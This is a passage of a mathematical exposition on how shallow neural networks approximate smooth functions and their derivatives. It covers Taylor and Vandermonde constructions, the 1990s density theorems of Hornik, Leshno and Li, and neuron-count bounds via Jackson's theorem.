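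The smoothness of σ matters only near b, because for small h every neuron's input stays close to b for all x in the compact region. Hutter, in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory*, notes that the same proof works if σ is smooth on just one interval, as long as it isn't a polynomial there. For example, the ELU equals t for t ≥ 0 and e^t − 1 for t < 0, so its second derivative jumps at zero. But with b = −1 and a small h, the neurons use only the exponential part, where no derivative is zero, so ELU networks can approximate every power of x together with all its derivatives.

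### Picking out a power with the Vandermonde system

The inner weights don't have to be evenly spaced. Attali and Pagès (1995), in *Approximation of functions by perceptrons*, gave a constructive proof for smooth activation functions whose derivatives are all nonzero at 0. They developed the approach in *Approximations of Functions by a Multilayer Perceptron* (1997), with a proof they call "radically elementary" that is based on the Taylor expansion and the Vandermonde determinant.

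Pick n + 1 different numbers w₀, …, w_n and use the inner weights hw₀, …, hw_n, with the same bias b for every neuron. If the outer weights are a₀, …, a_n, the coefficient of x^l in the network's Taylor expansion is

(σ^(l)(b)h^l/l!) · Σ aⱼwⱼ^l.

To keep x^p and remove every other power up to n, the outer weights must satisfy

Σ aⱼwⱼ^l = 1 for l = p, and 0 for every other l from 0 to n.

These are n + 1 linear equations in n + 1 unknowns. Their coefficients form a Vandermonde matrix, whose columns list the powers 1, wⱼ, wⱼ², …, wⱼⁿ. Its determinant is the product of all the differences wⱼ − wᵢ with i < j. Since the wⱼ are all different, the determinant isn't zero, and the system has exactly one solution. Multiplying that solution by p!/(σ^(p)(b)h^p) makes the coefficient of x^p equal to 1. The lowest power the equations don't constrain is x^(n+1), so the error is at most of order h^(n+1−p).

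Take n = 2 and p = 2, with the numbers 0, 1 and 3. The equations are

a₀ + a₁ + a₂ = 0, a₁ + 3a₂ = 0 and a₁ + 9a₂ = 1.

Their solution is a₀ = 1/3, a₁ = −1/2 and a₂ = 1/6. For softplus with b = 0, this gives

[s(0)/3 − s(hx)/2 + s(3hx)/6]·8/h² = x² − 13h²x⁴/24 + …

Inner weights of −1, 0 and 1 would have given outer weights of 1/2, −1 and 1/2, which reproduce the earlier softplus network. That network's error is thirteen times smaller at the same h, so the choice of inner weights affects the accuracy, although any distinct values work. *Efficient Learning of Generative Models via Finite-Difference Score Matching* (2020) solves the same kind of system to isolate one term of a function's Taylor expansion along a chosen direction.

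To obtain a whole polynomial c₀ + c₁x + … + c_nxⁿ at once, we change the right-hand side of the system so that the l-th sum equals l!·c_l/(σ^(l)(b)h^l). This requires every derivative of σ up to order n to be nonzero at the same b, which explains the assumption in the 1995 paper. A network with n + 1 neurons can then approximate any polynomial of degree n as closely as we like, and reducing the error changes only the weights, not the number of neurons.

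All the neurons can also share one bias, chosen in advance. In their 1997 paper, Attali and Pagès offer a partial answer to Hornik's conjecture about the universality of the bias.

The polynomial from the previous section, 2x³/3 + x/4, shows both steps of the two-step argument together. It approximates x|x| on [−1, 1] with errors of about 0.101 in value and 0.25 in slope. Since it has only odd powers, two tanh neurons with zero biases are enough. With h = 0.1, let their inner weights be 0.05 and 0.15, as in the cube network. Making the coefficient of x equal to 1/4 and that of x³ equal to 2/3 gives

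g(x) = 2005.625 tanh(0.05x) − 666.875 tanh(0.15x).

This network differs from the polynomial by at most about 0.007 in value and 0.033 in slope. It differs from x|x| itself by at most about 0.104 in value and 0.252 in slope, so nearly all of the error comes from the polynomial. To do much better, we would need a polynomial of higher degree and more neurons to match it.

### Several inputs: mixed derivatives in the weights

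With d inputs, the neuron σ(w·x + b) has a weight for each input, and we can differentiate in each weight separately. Differentiating once in w₁ and once in w₂ brings out the factor x₁x₂. In general, for a multi-index α,

D^α σ(w·x + b), taken in w at w = 0, equals x^α σ^(|α|)(b),

where x^α is the monomial x₁^α₁ · … · x_d^α_d. This gives every monomial directly. The condition on σ is also the same as before, since the right-hand side contains only an ordinary derivative of σ at b.

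To turn a mixed derivative into a network, we take a step forwards and a step backwards in each weight. For x₁x₂ this needs four neurons:

Four neurons in one layer can approximate the polynomial x₁x₂. If σ is twice differentiable at b and σ″(b) ≠ 0, then for small h the product x₁x₂ is approximately [σ(h(x₁ + x₂) + b) − σ(h(x₁ − x₂) + b) − σ(h(−x₁ + x₂) + b) + σ(−h(x₁ + x₂) + b)] / (4h²σ″(b)). When each term in the numerator is Taylor-expanded about b, the constant and first-order parts cancel, and the second-order parts add up to 4h²σ″(b)x₁x₂.

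*Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* uses the same pattern for a product of m numbers q₁, …, q_m. There is one neuron for each of the 2^m ways to choose the signs in ±q₁ ± … ± q_m, and the sign of its outer weight is the product of those signs. If q₁ appears an even number of times in a term of the Taylor expansion, or not at all, flipping the sign of q₁ leaves the term unchanged but reverses the outer weight, so the two neurons' contributions to that term cancel. The same holds for the other numbers. A term survives only if every number appears in it an odd number of times, and the lowest-degree such term is the product q₁q₂ · … · q_m.

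If A is the sum of the absolute values |q₁| + … + |q_m|, *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* bounds the error in value by

h · A^(m+1) · S / ((m + 1)! · |σ^(m)(b)|),

where S is the largest absolute value of σ^(m+1) within A of b. This needs only m + 1 derivatives of σ. With one more derivative, the error is of order h², because the next terms after the product also cancel. Since the finite difference is taken in the weights, we can differentiate it in x just as we did with one input, and the derivatives converge too.

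A repeated input counts as several equal factors, so x₁²x₂ has the factors q₁ = q₂ = x₁ and q₃ = x₂. There are eight sign patterns, but for each sign of x₂, the two patterns in which the copies of x₁ cancel give the same neuron, so only six different neurons remain. *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions* (2017) gives the general count as the product of αᵢ + 1 over all the exponents αᵢ. Networks with several layers can instead build a product in stages.

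### Several inputs: powers of weighted sums

We can also reduce the problem to one input using ridge functions, which depend on x only through a single weighted sum. For two inputs x and y, the product is a difference of two squares:

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4.

Each square depends on one weighted sum, x + y or x − y, so we can replace it with a network for t², where t is that sum. De Ryck and colleagues count six neurons, three for each square. When both squares use the same b and h, the constant neurons cancel. The remaining four form the same network we derived for x₁x₂ from the mixed derivative.

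With softplus and b = 0, the product network equals

xy − h²xy(x² + y²)/12 + …

On the square where x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the leading errors are h²/6 in value, h²/3 in each slope and h²/2 in each second derivative. For h = 0.1 these are about 0.0017, 0.0033 and 0.005.

Monomials of higher degree work similarly, but need more weighted sums. Expanding (v·x)ⁿ for a vector v gives every monomial of degree n, each multiplied by a number that depends on v. If we do this for as many vectors as there are monomials, we get a linear system with the monomials as its unknowns. For suitable vectors the system has a unique solution, which writes each monomial as a combination of n-th powers. De Ryck and colleagues use the vectors whose entries are nonnegative whole numbers with sum n, divided by n. For two inputs and n = 2, these vectors are (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1), and the solution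 for the mixed term is

xy = 2((x + y)/2)² − x²/2 − y²/2.

*SAD Neural Networks* (2025) groups a polynomial's terms by degree and writes each group using powers of weighted sums of the inputs. De Ryck and colleagues add the constant 1 as an extra input, so that the n-th power of a weighted sum also contains the monomials of lower degree.

We could also solve for all the outer weights at once, as in the Vandermonde system for one input. The matrix now lists the value of every monomial, up to the chosen degree, at every weight vector. *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* (2020) uses such a generalised Vandermonde matrix in its algebraic proof of universal approximation. With several inputs, the matrix can be singular even when the weight vectors are all different. For two inputs and degree 2, there are six monomials (1, x, y, x², xy and y²), so we need six weight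 vectors. If six different vectors all lie on the circle w₁² + w₂² = 1, the polynomial 1 − w₁² − w₂² is zero at each of them, so the matrix is singular. Moving any one of them off the circle makes it invertible.

The directions of the weight vectors matter even with unlimited neurons. If each neuron can use only one of the two inputs x and y, the network's output is a function of x plus a function of y, and no such sum can approximate xy closely on a square. Leshno and colleagues give the exact condition for continuous targets when σ isn't a polynomial and the weight vectors can have any length but must point in directions from a given set. The networks are dense unless some nonzero polynomial, with all its terms of the same degree, is zero on the whole set. In the example, the polynomial w₁w₂ is zero on both axes. With two inputs, any finite set of directions fails, because we can build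 such a polynomial by multiplying linear factors, one that is zero along each direction. A network for a single polynomial needs only finitely many directions, but the number must be able to grow with the degree.

The derivatives carry over from one input to several by the chain rule. If u is a function of one variable, then

D^β u(v·x) = v^β u^(|β|)(v·x).

Here v^β is a fixed number, and v·x stays in a bounded interval for x in the compact set K. An approximation to u in the one-variable C^k norm therefore gives an approximation to u(v·x) in the C^k norm on K, with an error at most a fixed multiple of the original error. Any polynomial in d variables is a finite sum of one-variable polynomials, each applied to a weighted sum of the inputs. Once we choose the polynomial, the weighted sums and their coefficients are fixed, so we can take h small enough to keep the total error below ε/2 in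 the values and in every partial derivative up to order k.

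## How did the proofs of the 1990s differ, and which activation functions did they cover?

Suppose σ has derivatives of every order on some open interval and isn't a polynomial there. The two steps together prove that, for every f in C^k on an open set containing K and every ε > 0, some shallow network is within ε of f in the C^k norm on K. This result holds for every k and covers the logistic function, tanh, softplus, the sine and the ELU.

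Other proofs from the 1990s establish similar theorems, some without polynomials or Taylor expansions. They require different conditions on σ, and several show only that the network exists.

### The polynomial comes before the step size

The two-step proof requires choices in a fixed order. Given f, K and ε, we first choose a polynomial within ε/2 of f in the C^k norm. We then write it as a sum of one-variable polynomials, each applied to a weighted sum of the inputs, which determines the number of neurons in the network. Next, from the interval where σ is smooth, we choose a bias at which all the derivatives of σ we divide by are nonzero. Finally, we choose a step size h small enough that the network is within ε/2 of the polynomial.

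The step size has to come last because it depends on the polynomial. The exponential activation function shows this clearly. With bias 0, the central finite difference for x^m is exactly y^m, where

y = (e^(hx/2) − e^(−hx/2))/h.

The network for a polynomial q therefore computes q(y) instead of q(x). At x = 1 and h = 0.1, y is about 1.0004. The difference hardly matters for x², but the Chebyshev polynomial Tₙ has slope n² at x = 1 and grows very quickly beyond that point.

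| Degree n | Tₙ(1) | Network's value at x = 1, h = 0.1 | Network's value at x = 1, h = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.002 | 1.00002 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.042 | 1.0004 |
| 100 | 1 | 9.0 | 1.042 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.7 trillion | 9.0 |

For every polynomial there is a small enough h, but no single h works for all polynomials. In this example, h has to shrink in proportion to 1/n to keep the error at x = 1 the same. A smaller ε usually requires a polynomial of higher degree, and therefore a smaller h.

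This version of the theorem doesn't cover some activation functions, such as σ(t) = |t|³, which has two continuous derivatives. This function equals t³ to the right of zero and −t³ to the left, so it isn't smooth on any interval around zero and is a polynomial on every other interval. If b isn't zero and h is small, every neuron's input stays on one side of zero, and the network computes a cubic no matter how many neurons it has. Shallow networks with this σ can still approximate every C² function and its first two derivatives, but proving this requires another idea.

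### The first condition: an integrable derivative

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White were the first to take up the approximation of derivatives, in their 1990 paper *Universal Approximation of an Unknown Mapping and Its Derivatives Using Multilayer Feedforward Networks*. As Hornik later summarised it, they required that for some l ≥ k, σ has l continuous derivatives and the integral

∫ |σ^(l)(t)| dt

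over the whole line is finite and not zero. They called such functions l-finite.

The logistic function is l-finite for l = 1, because its slope is always positive and integrates to its total rise, which is 1. Softplus is not l-finite for l = 1, because its slope approaches 1 and so has an infinite integral. It is l-finite for l = 2, because its second derivative is the slope of the logistic function. Both functions are l-finite for every larger l, so the 1990 theorem covers them for every k. No polynomial is l-finite for any l, because its l-th derivative is either zero everywhere, which makes the integral zero, or a nonzero polynomial, which makes the integral infinite.

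Berzal describes the 1990 proof as based on a Fourier integral representation, which writes a function as a network with a continuum of neurons. The basic identity holds for any integrable function g:

∫ g(t + b) e^(−iωb) db = ĝ(ω) e^(iωt),

where ĝ is the Fourier transform of g. The left-hand side is a continuous sum of copies of g with different biases b. The right-hand side is a wave of frequency ω, multiplied by a number. If that number isn't zero, we can divide by it, so shifted copies of g produce the wave. Waves of different frequencies and directions then combine into the target, and a finite sum in place of the integral gives finitely many neurons. The identity shows why integrability is useful here: without it, the integral on the left may not converge.

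But l-finiteness rules out many reasonable activation functions. It excludes every nonconstant periodic function, including the sine, because the derivatives of such a function don't decay. It also excludes sin(t)/t, whose derivatives decay only about as fast as 1/t, too slowly for the integral to be finite.

### Hornik's proof by contradiction

Hornik's 1991 theorem removed these exclusions, requiring only that σ be in C^k, bounded and not constant. It is probably the most cited result on approximating derivatives. Its proof doesn't have two steps and uses no polynomial approximation, Taylor expansion or finite differences.

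The proof starts from an idea that Cybenko had used in 1989. If a collection of vectors in three-dimensional space doesn't span the space, they all lie in a plane, and some nonzero vector is perpendicular to all of them. The Hahn–Banach theorem is the counterpart for spaces of functions. For function values, it implies that if shallow networks are not dense on K, there is a nonzero signed measure μ on K (a distribution of positive and negative weight) such that

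∫ σ(w·x + b) dμ(x) = 0 for every w and b.

Cybenko proved that no such measure exists if σ is S-shaped. Hornik proved it for every bounded, nonconstant σ.

With one input, the argument is as follows. Blurring μ with a bell curve turns it into an ordinary integrable function g. Since the equation holds for every inner weight and bias, it also holds after the blurring:

∫ σ(t) g(at − c) dt = 0 for every a ≠ 0 and every c.

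Setting w = 0 in the equation for μ, with a bias where σ isn't zero, shows that the total weight of μ is zero, so the integral of g is zero too. Suppose g isn't zero everywhere. A theorem from Fourier analysis then implies that sums of stretched and shifted copies of g come as close as we like, in total absolute error, to any integrable function whose integral is zero. One such function is a narrow bump around a point s minus an identical bump around another point t. Because σ is bounded, its integral against this difference is also zero, so the average of σ near s equals its average near t. This holds for all pairs of points and bumps of any width, so σ is constant, which contradicts the assumption that σ isn't constant. Hence g is zero everywhere. The Fourier transform of a bell curve is never zero, so the blurring loses no information and μ is zero as well.

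For networks with several inputs, Hornik applies this to the projection of μ onto each line through the origin. All the projections are zero, and together they determine μ, so μ is zero.

Derivatives add one more layer. The C^k norm involves every partial derivative up to order k, so the Hahn–Banach theorem now gives one measure μ_α for each of them:

Λ(f) = Σ ∫ D^α f dμ_α, summed over |α| ≤ k.

If networks aren't dense in C^k, some Λ of this form is zero for every network but not for every f. Hornik smooths the measures in Λ with a small smooth bump, then integrates by parts to move the derivatives from f onto the smoothed measures. This leaves the integral of f against a single function. Shifting a neuron's input only changes its bias, so this integral is still zero for every neuron, and the values-only result implies that the function is zero. Letting the bump's width shrink to zero then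 shows that Λ(f) = 0 for every f, a contradiction.

The derivatives of σ don't have to be bounded. For example, the theorem covers sin(t²) for every k, even though its derivative, 2t cos(t²), is unbounded. Hornik assumes bounded derivatives only in another theorem, which concerns the average error when inputs range over the whole space, for example with a Gaussian distribution. *Universal approximation results for neural networks with non-polynomial activation function* (2024) extended universal approximation to other spaces of functions on non-compact domains.

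Since σ must be bounded, the theorem doesn't apply directly to softplus. But Hornik points out that if some network built from σ is bounded and not constant, we can use that network as the activation function. For softplus s, the difference s(t + 1) − s(t) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so two softplus neurons make one bounded neuron. Taking differences l times does the same for any l-finite function, so this method extends the 1991 theorem to everything the 1990 theorem covered. The method doesn't work for the exponential, because every finite sum of exponential neurons is either constant or unbounded.

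The journal printed the paper's first theorem, on average errors in the values, with the condition "unbounded and nonconstant". "Unbounded" is a misprint for "bounded", the word in the abstract and the proof. The theorem is false as printed, because the function t² is unbounded and nonconstant, and networks that use it are not dense.

The price of the argument is that it produces no network and no weights.

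### Only polynomials fail

Boundedness is sufficient but not necessary, since the exponential also works. For approximating function values, Leshno and colleagues showed in 1993 that the exact condition is that σ is not a polynomial. *Universal approximation results for neural networks with non-polynomial activation function* also credits Mhaskar and Micchelli, and Chen and Chen, with extensions to non-polynomial σ.

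If the activation function σ is a polynomial, there are functions that a shallow network cannot approximate beyond a fixed accuracy, however many neurons it has. For example, with σ(t) = t² and one input, every shallow network computes a polynomial of degree at most 2. The closest such polynomial to x³ on [−1, 1] is 3x/4, which is off by up to 1/4. These networks can reach every polynomial up to the degree of σ, and *Qualitative neural network approximation over R and C* (2022) also proves this for complex inputs. Since the C^k error is at least as large as the error in the values, polynomial activation functions also fail when derivatives must be approximated. The restriction applies only to shallow networks. *Approximation and interpolation of deep neural networks* (2023) proves that if the depth is unlimited, any continuous σ works unless its graph is a straight line.

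For the other direction, Leshno and colleagues reduce the problem to one input and treat smooth activation functions with the Taylor argument of the previous section. A rough σ they first make smooth, by convolving it with a bump φ, a smooth function that is zero outside some bounded interval:

(σ∗φ)(t) = ∫ σ(t − y) φ(y) dy.

The result has derivatives of every order even if σ has none. It is also a limit of networks. If we cut the interval into m equal pieces of length Δ and choose a point yᵢ in each, then

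Σ σ(t − yᵢ) φ(yᵢ) Δ, with i running from 1 to m,

is a shallow network with m neurons, whose values approach those of σ∗φ as m grows. So anything that neurons with activation function σ∗φ can approximate, neurons with activation function σ can approximate too.

This works even if σ has jumps. The sum can differ noticeably from the integral near each jump, but Leshno and colleagues make the total length of the affected intervals small, and because σ is locally bounded, those intervals contribute little. Their theorem requires only that σ is bounded on every bounded interval and that its discontinuities, together with their limit points, form a set of length zero. Hornik had described whether the continuity assumption could be dropped entirely as an open and challenging problem, and they offered this result as a satisfactory answer.

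The smoothed function has to be non-polynomial, or the Taylor argument can't use it. Suppose that σ∗φ were a polynomial for every bump φ. Different bumps might give polynomials of different degrees, so Leshno and colleagues first show that the degrees have a common limit. Fix an interval, and for each n let Vₙ be the set of bumps on that interval for which σ∗φ has degree at most n. These sets are closed linear subspaces, and together they contain every bump. By Baire's theorem, one of them contains a small ball, and a linear subspace that contains a ball is the whole space. So a single n works for all the bumps. Differentiating n + 1 times then gives

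∫ σ(t − y) φ^(n+1)(y) dy = 0

for every bump φ, which means that the derivative of σ of order n + 1 is zero in the weak sense. Hence σ is itself a polynomial, except possibly on a set of length zero. Leshno and colleagues considered the common limit on the degrees a folklore result and were surprised not to find it in the literature.

*Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2019) gives one shorter way to finish the proof, using the Fourier transform generalised to functions that don't decay. If σ grows no faster than some power of t, its transform is concentrated at frequency zero exactly when σ is a polynomial. Smoothing σ multiplies its transform by the bump's transform, and any nonzero frequency in σ remains for some width of bump. So if all the smoothed versions are polynomials, σ is too. The growth condition excludes the exponential, which is already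 smooth and doesn't need this step.

For continuous σ, Leshno and colleagues also mention a theorem that Laurent Schwartz published in 1947. If σ isn't a polynomial, sums of shifted copies of σ come arbitrarily close to some function of the form e^(λt) cos(νt), with λ and ν not both zero. That function is smooth and isn't a polynomial, so the Taylor argument applies to it directly. Hutter even credits Schwartz with the first proof of the density theorem.

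Schwartz's theory also helps determine which inner weights a network needs. Tasdighi Kalat (2019), in *approximation theory of the mlp model in neural networks*, a set of slides on Allan Pinkus's survey of the same name, lists several such results for approximating function values with one input. If σ is smooth and non-polynomial on an open interval, the biases can all come from that interval, and the inner weights can come from any sequence that tends to zero, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4, .... The Taylor argument likewise needs only weights near zero.

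If σ is continuous and integrable, like the bell curve e^(−t²), every inner weight can equal 1. If linear combinations of shifted copies of σ weren't dense, the Hahn–Banach theorem would give a nonzero measure μ on a bounded interval for which the product of the Fourier transforms of σ and μ is zero everywhere. The transform of such a measure is zero only at isolated points, so the transform of σ would have to be zero everywhere else, and by continuity at those points too, which is impossible unless σ is itself zero. Sine networks, however, need a variety of inner weights, because any linear combination of shifted sines with inner weight 1 has the form a sin t + c cos t.

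### Carrying the result over to derivatives

The 1993 theorem covers only function values, and the smoothing step in its proof can fail to approximate derivatives. Let σ be the step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and let φ be a bump with area 1. Then σ∗φ is a smooth S-shaped curve, but the sum that approximates it is a staircase. The staircase is flat between jumps, so its slope doesn't approach the curve's slope however many neurons are used.

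If σ is in C^k, this problem disappears. Differentiating the sum m times, for any m up to k, gives

Σ σ^(m)(t − yᵢ) φ(yᵢ) Δ,

which is the same kind of sum with σ^(m) in place of σ. Since σ^(m) is continuous, the sum converges to the convolution of σ^(m) with φ, which is the m-th derivative of σ∗φ. The networks therefore approach σ∗φ in the C^k norm on every bounded interval. The two-step argument then works with σ∗φ as the activation function, at the cost of a third approximation. We choose a polynomial within ε/3 of the target, then a step size, and finally the number of pieces m. The order matters again. The outer weights grow as h shrinks, and they multiply any error in imitating σ∗φ, so m depends on h.

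Li (1996), in *Simultaneous approximations of multivariate functions and their derivatives by neural networks*, proved the derivative theorem for every σ in C^k that isn't a polynomial, including |t|³ for k = 2. The proof apparently uses Bernstein polynomials. Li's networks approximate f together with whichever of its partial derivatives up to order k exist and are continuous. For example, f(x₁, x₂) = |x₁|x₂² has no derivative in x₁ where x₁ = 0 and x₂ ≠ 0, but its first and second derivatives in x₂ are continuous everywhere, so a network can approximate f and both of those derivatives at once.

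Pinkus included a theorem of the same kind in his survey *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks* (1999), where MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an older name for the networks discussed here. Hutter's outline of the proof follows a different route, which reuses the trick of approximating the highest derivative and integrating. As in the two-step argument, it is enough to approximate a polynomial q of one variable. If σ isn't a polynomial, neither is σ^(k). The values-only theorem therefore gives a network with activation function σ^(k) that is close to the k-th derivative of q:

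q^(k)(x) ≈ Σ aⱼ σ^(k)(wⱼx + bⱼ).

Integrating both sides k times turns a neuron σ^(k)(wx + b) with w ≠ 0 into σ(wx + b)/w^k, a neuron with activation function σ. As before, integration keeps the errors small.

The constants of integration, together with any neurons for which w = 0, add up to a polynomial of degree at most k, which the network must also approximate. The finite differences from the Taylor argument can approximate x^m and its derivatives up to order k, for m ≤ k. This requires only k continuous derivatives of σ. The error may shrink more slowly than h², but it still goes to zero.

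The table shows how the conditions on σ for approximating derivatives loosened during the decade.

| Activation function | Integrable derivative (1990) | Bounded (1991) | Not a polynomial (1996) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, tanh | covered | covered | covered |
| Softplus | covered | covered after taking a difference | covered |
| sin t, sin(t)/t | not covered | covered | covered |
| Absolute value of t, cubed (k ≤ 2) | not covered | covered after taking differences | covered |
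| e^t | not covered | not covered | covered |
| t² | not covered | not covered | not covered, and networks fail |

These differences have little practical effect for anyone using a common smooth activation function, since even the 1990 theorem covers the logistic function, tanh and softplus. The later theorems are more useful for explaining why the choice of σ matters so little. Some proofs required σ to be S-shaped, bounded or integrable, but the result holds for any sufficiently smooth σ that is not a polynomial.

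### Why σ needs k derivatives

A shallow network is a finite sum of neurons, so its derivatives can jump where theirs do. With σ(t) = |t|³, the third derivative of a neuron jumps wherever the neuron's input crosses zero. Jumps at the same place can cancel, but if they all cancel, the network is a single cubic polynomial. So for k = 3 these networks can't approximate a function such as x⁴ on [−1, 1], although for k = 2 they can approximate every function in C². The condition that σ is in C^k excludes such cases.

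Requiring σ to have k derivatives is convenient but not necessary. ELU networks are dense in C^k for every k, although the ELU has no second derivative at zero. A proof only needs enough networks that have k derivatives throughout K, and the condition on σ guarantees that every network has them.

Berzal's tutorial states the derivative theorem without requiring σ to be in C^k, and the ramp function is a counterexample to that version. The tutorial deduces the theorem from Hornik's, which its appendix states correctly, with σ in C^k. The proof needs this assumption because Λ contains partial derivatives, some of which don't exist for a neuron with a kink. It is therefore a sound proof of Hornik's theorem but not of the broader statement.

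### Proofs that write down the network

A few proofs of the period give the weights explicitly, including the Taylor-based proof by Attali and Pagès. Some of these obtain the weights directly from the target function, without first constructing a polynomial.

With one input, every C^1 function on [0, 1] is a continuous sum of step functions. If H is the function that jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, then

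f(x) = f(0) + ∫ f′(t) H(x − t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

The outer weight of the step at t is the slope of f at t. Yoshifusa Ito, in *Representation of functions by superpositions of a step or sigmoid function*, obtained similar representations for several inputs with the Radon transform, which consists of the integrals of f over all planes (or lines, for two inputs). The inversion formula writes f as a continuous sum of ridge functions, and each ridge function is a sum of steps. Replacing the continuous sum with a finite one gives a network. Steps cannot approximate derivatives, for the same reason the staircase cannot, but smooth S-shaped neurons can replace them. In the early 1990s, Ito then studied the approximation of differentiable functions and their derivatives on compact sets. Ito (2008), in *Simultaneous Approximations of Polynomials and Derivatives and Their Applications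 to Neural Networks*, constructed shallow networks that approximate polynomials together with their derivatives, which is the second half of the two-step argument.

Pierre Cardaliaguet and Guillaume Euvrard gave a particularly direct construction in *Approximation of a Function and its Derivative with a Neural Network* (1992). They used bell-shaped functions, which we can make from S-shaped neurons by subtracting one from a shifted copy of itself. Let β be such a bell, with area I. Place copies of it on a grid with spacing 1/n, stretch each to width s, and multiply it by the value of f at that grid point:

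F(x) = (1/(nsI)) · Σ f(j/n) β((x − j/n)/s), with j running over the grid.

This is a weighted average of f around x, much like the convolution in the proof that polynomials are dense. If the bells are narrow but much wider than the gaps between them, the average is close to f(x), and its slope is close to the same average of f′. The outer weights are samples of f, so they can be found without optimisation or solving a system of equations.

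The width s of the bells must be chosen carefully for the slope of F to be accurate. For example, suppose f(x) = 1, β(t) = e^(−t²) and the grid spacing is 0.0001. If s equals the grid spacing, then away from the ends of the grid F differs from 1 by at most about 0.0001. But this error oscillates once per grid interval, so the slope of F reaches 6.5 there, although the slope of f is zero. Doubling s reduces the slope error to less than a trillionth. Cardaliaguet and Euvrard avoid the oscillation by letting s shrink more slowly than 1/n, so that more and more bells overlap at each point as n grows.

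Their inner weights are 1/s, so they grow as the approximation improves, whereas those in the Taylor construction shrink towards zero. Their network also needs more neurons for every gain in accuracy, even for x², for which the Taylor construction needs only three at any accuracy.

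## How many neurons does the argument need?

For non-polynomial targets, the number of neurons in the Taylor construction depends on how fast the degree of the approximating polynomial has to grow as ε shrinks. That growth rate depends on how smooth the target is.

### The count for a fixed degree

With one input, the Vandermonde system uses n + 1 neurons for a polynomial of degree n. With d inputs, its generalised version uses one neuron for each of the C(n + d, d) monomials of degree at most n. So C(n + d, d) neurons with a shared bias can approximate every polynomial of degree at most n to any accuracy in the C^k norm.

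Hutter counts the neurons for the other route, which uses powers of weighted sums. This route uses one direction for each monomial of degree exactly n, and n + 1 neurons for each direction. For degree 10 and three inputs, this gives 66 × 11 = 726 neurons, whereas the Vandermonde method needs 286. For a fixed number of inputs d, both counts grow like n^d.

It isn't clear how close these counts are to the minimum. Schmitt (1999), in *Lower Bounds on the Complexity of Approximating Continuous Functions*, proved that the size of sigmoidal networks approximating polynomials of degree n must grow at least in proportion to (log n)^(1/4). For degree one million, (log n)^(1/4) is about 2, while the construction for one input uses a million and one neurons.

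### Density puts no limit on the degree

The function cos(100πx) alternates between 1 and −1 at 201 equally spaced points on [−1, 1]. A polynomial that approximates it with error below 1 everywhere must have the same sign as the cosine at each of these points, so it changes sign 200 times and has degree at least 200. Dividing the cosine by (100π)^k gives a function with C^k norm 1, whose k-th derivative is still a wave of amplitude 1. The same argument applies to that derivative, so a polynomial with a C^k error below 1 still needs a degree of about 200.

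Replacing 100 with a larger number raises the required degree without limit. So no single degree is enough for every function with C^k norm 1, even for an error of 0.99. Density only guarantees a suitable polynomial for each target separately, so the theorem alone doesn't give a network size.

This changes if the target has more derivatives than the network has to match. Suppose the target has r derivatives, with r > k, all at most 1 in size. A wave of frequency ω that meets this condition has height at most ω^(−r), and its k-th derivative has height at most ω^(−(r−k)). Once ω exceeds ε^(−1/(r−k)), the wave contributes less than ε to the C^k norm, so the polynomial doesn't have to approximate it. Since the degree needed for a wave is roughly proportional to its frequency, a degree of order ε^(−1/(r−k)) should be enough.

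### Jackson's theorem

Dunham Jackson proved this kind of bound in 1911. If f has r continuous derivatives on an interval, some polynomial of degree n is within a constant times n^(−r) of f. For one input, the version with derivatives follows from the integration trick. The k-th derivative of f has r − k continuous derivatives, so Jackson's theorem gives a polynomial of degree n − k that approximates it with error of order n^(−(r−k)). Integrating k times gives a polynomial of degree n with a C^k error of the same order. The exponent is the same for several inputs, although the proof is different and the constant depends on d.

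The explicit polynomials in the earlier density proofs don't reach this rate. For example, a Bernstein polynomial needs degree 250,000 to come within a millionth of x², which itself has degree 2. Bernstein polynomials and the kernel (1 − |z|²)ⁿ both average the target over a distance of about 1/√n, and the resulting error is usually of order 1/n however smooth the target is. Jackson's method uses averages over distances of about 1/n and combines them so that more of the error cancels.

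The function x|x| from the earlier sections illustrates the rate. Its second derivative jumps at zero but is bounded, so the rate applies with r = 2, and for k = 1 the error should shrink like 1/n. Bernstein found that the best polynomial approximation of degree n to |x| on [−1, 1] has an error of about 0.28/n, so the error for the slope 2|x| is about 0.56/n. An error of 0.01 in the slope requires a polynomial of degree 56, whose integral has degree 57. That integral has only odd powers, so 29 tanh neurons with zero biases are enough. An error of 0.001 requires about 280 neurons.

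Some functions need far fewer neurons. A polynomial of degree 10 can approximate e^x on [−1, 1] to within 3 × 10⁻¹¹, so 11 neurons can do almost as well. For analytic functions like this one, which equal their Taylor series near every point, the error shrinks geometrically as the degree grows, rather than as a power of the degree.

### The curse of dimensionality

For d inputs, the number of neurons is of order n^d and the degree n is of order ε^(−1/(r−k)), so the number of neurons N is of order

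ε^(−d/(r−k)).

Each additional derivative we want to match makes the network larger. For a target with three inputs and four derivatives, and with ε = 0.01, the formula gives, ignoring constants, 32 neurons for the values alone, 100 if the first derivatives must match too, 1,000 for the second derivatives and a million for the third. For k = r the formula no longer applies, and we have only density without a rate.

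The number of inputs matters even more. The table gives the number of monomials, and hence of neurons, for two degrees. If r − k = 2, raising the degree from 10 to 100 reduces the error bound by a factor of 100.

| Inputs d | Degree at most 10 | Degree at most 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 101 |
| 2 | 66 | 5,151 |
| 3 | 286 | 176,851 |
| 10 | 184,756 | about 47 trillion |

At a fixed degree of 10, the number of neurons grows like the tenth power of d, which is fast but not exponential. The exponential growth comes from improving the accuracy. With r − k = 2, halving the error multiplies that number by 2^(d/2), about 2.8 for three inputs and 32 for ten.

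Extra smoothness can offset a higher input dimension, because the exponent d/(r − k) stays the same if r − k grows in proportion to d. For example, a target with 10 inputs and 20 more derivatives than we need to match requires only about ε^(−1/2) neurons, up to a constant that may be very large. But in most applications we can't be sure the target is that smooth.

### One hidden layer for every target

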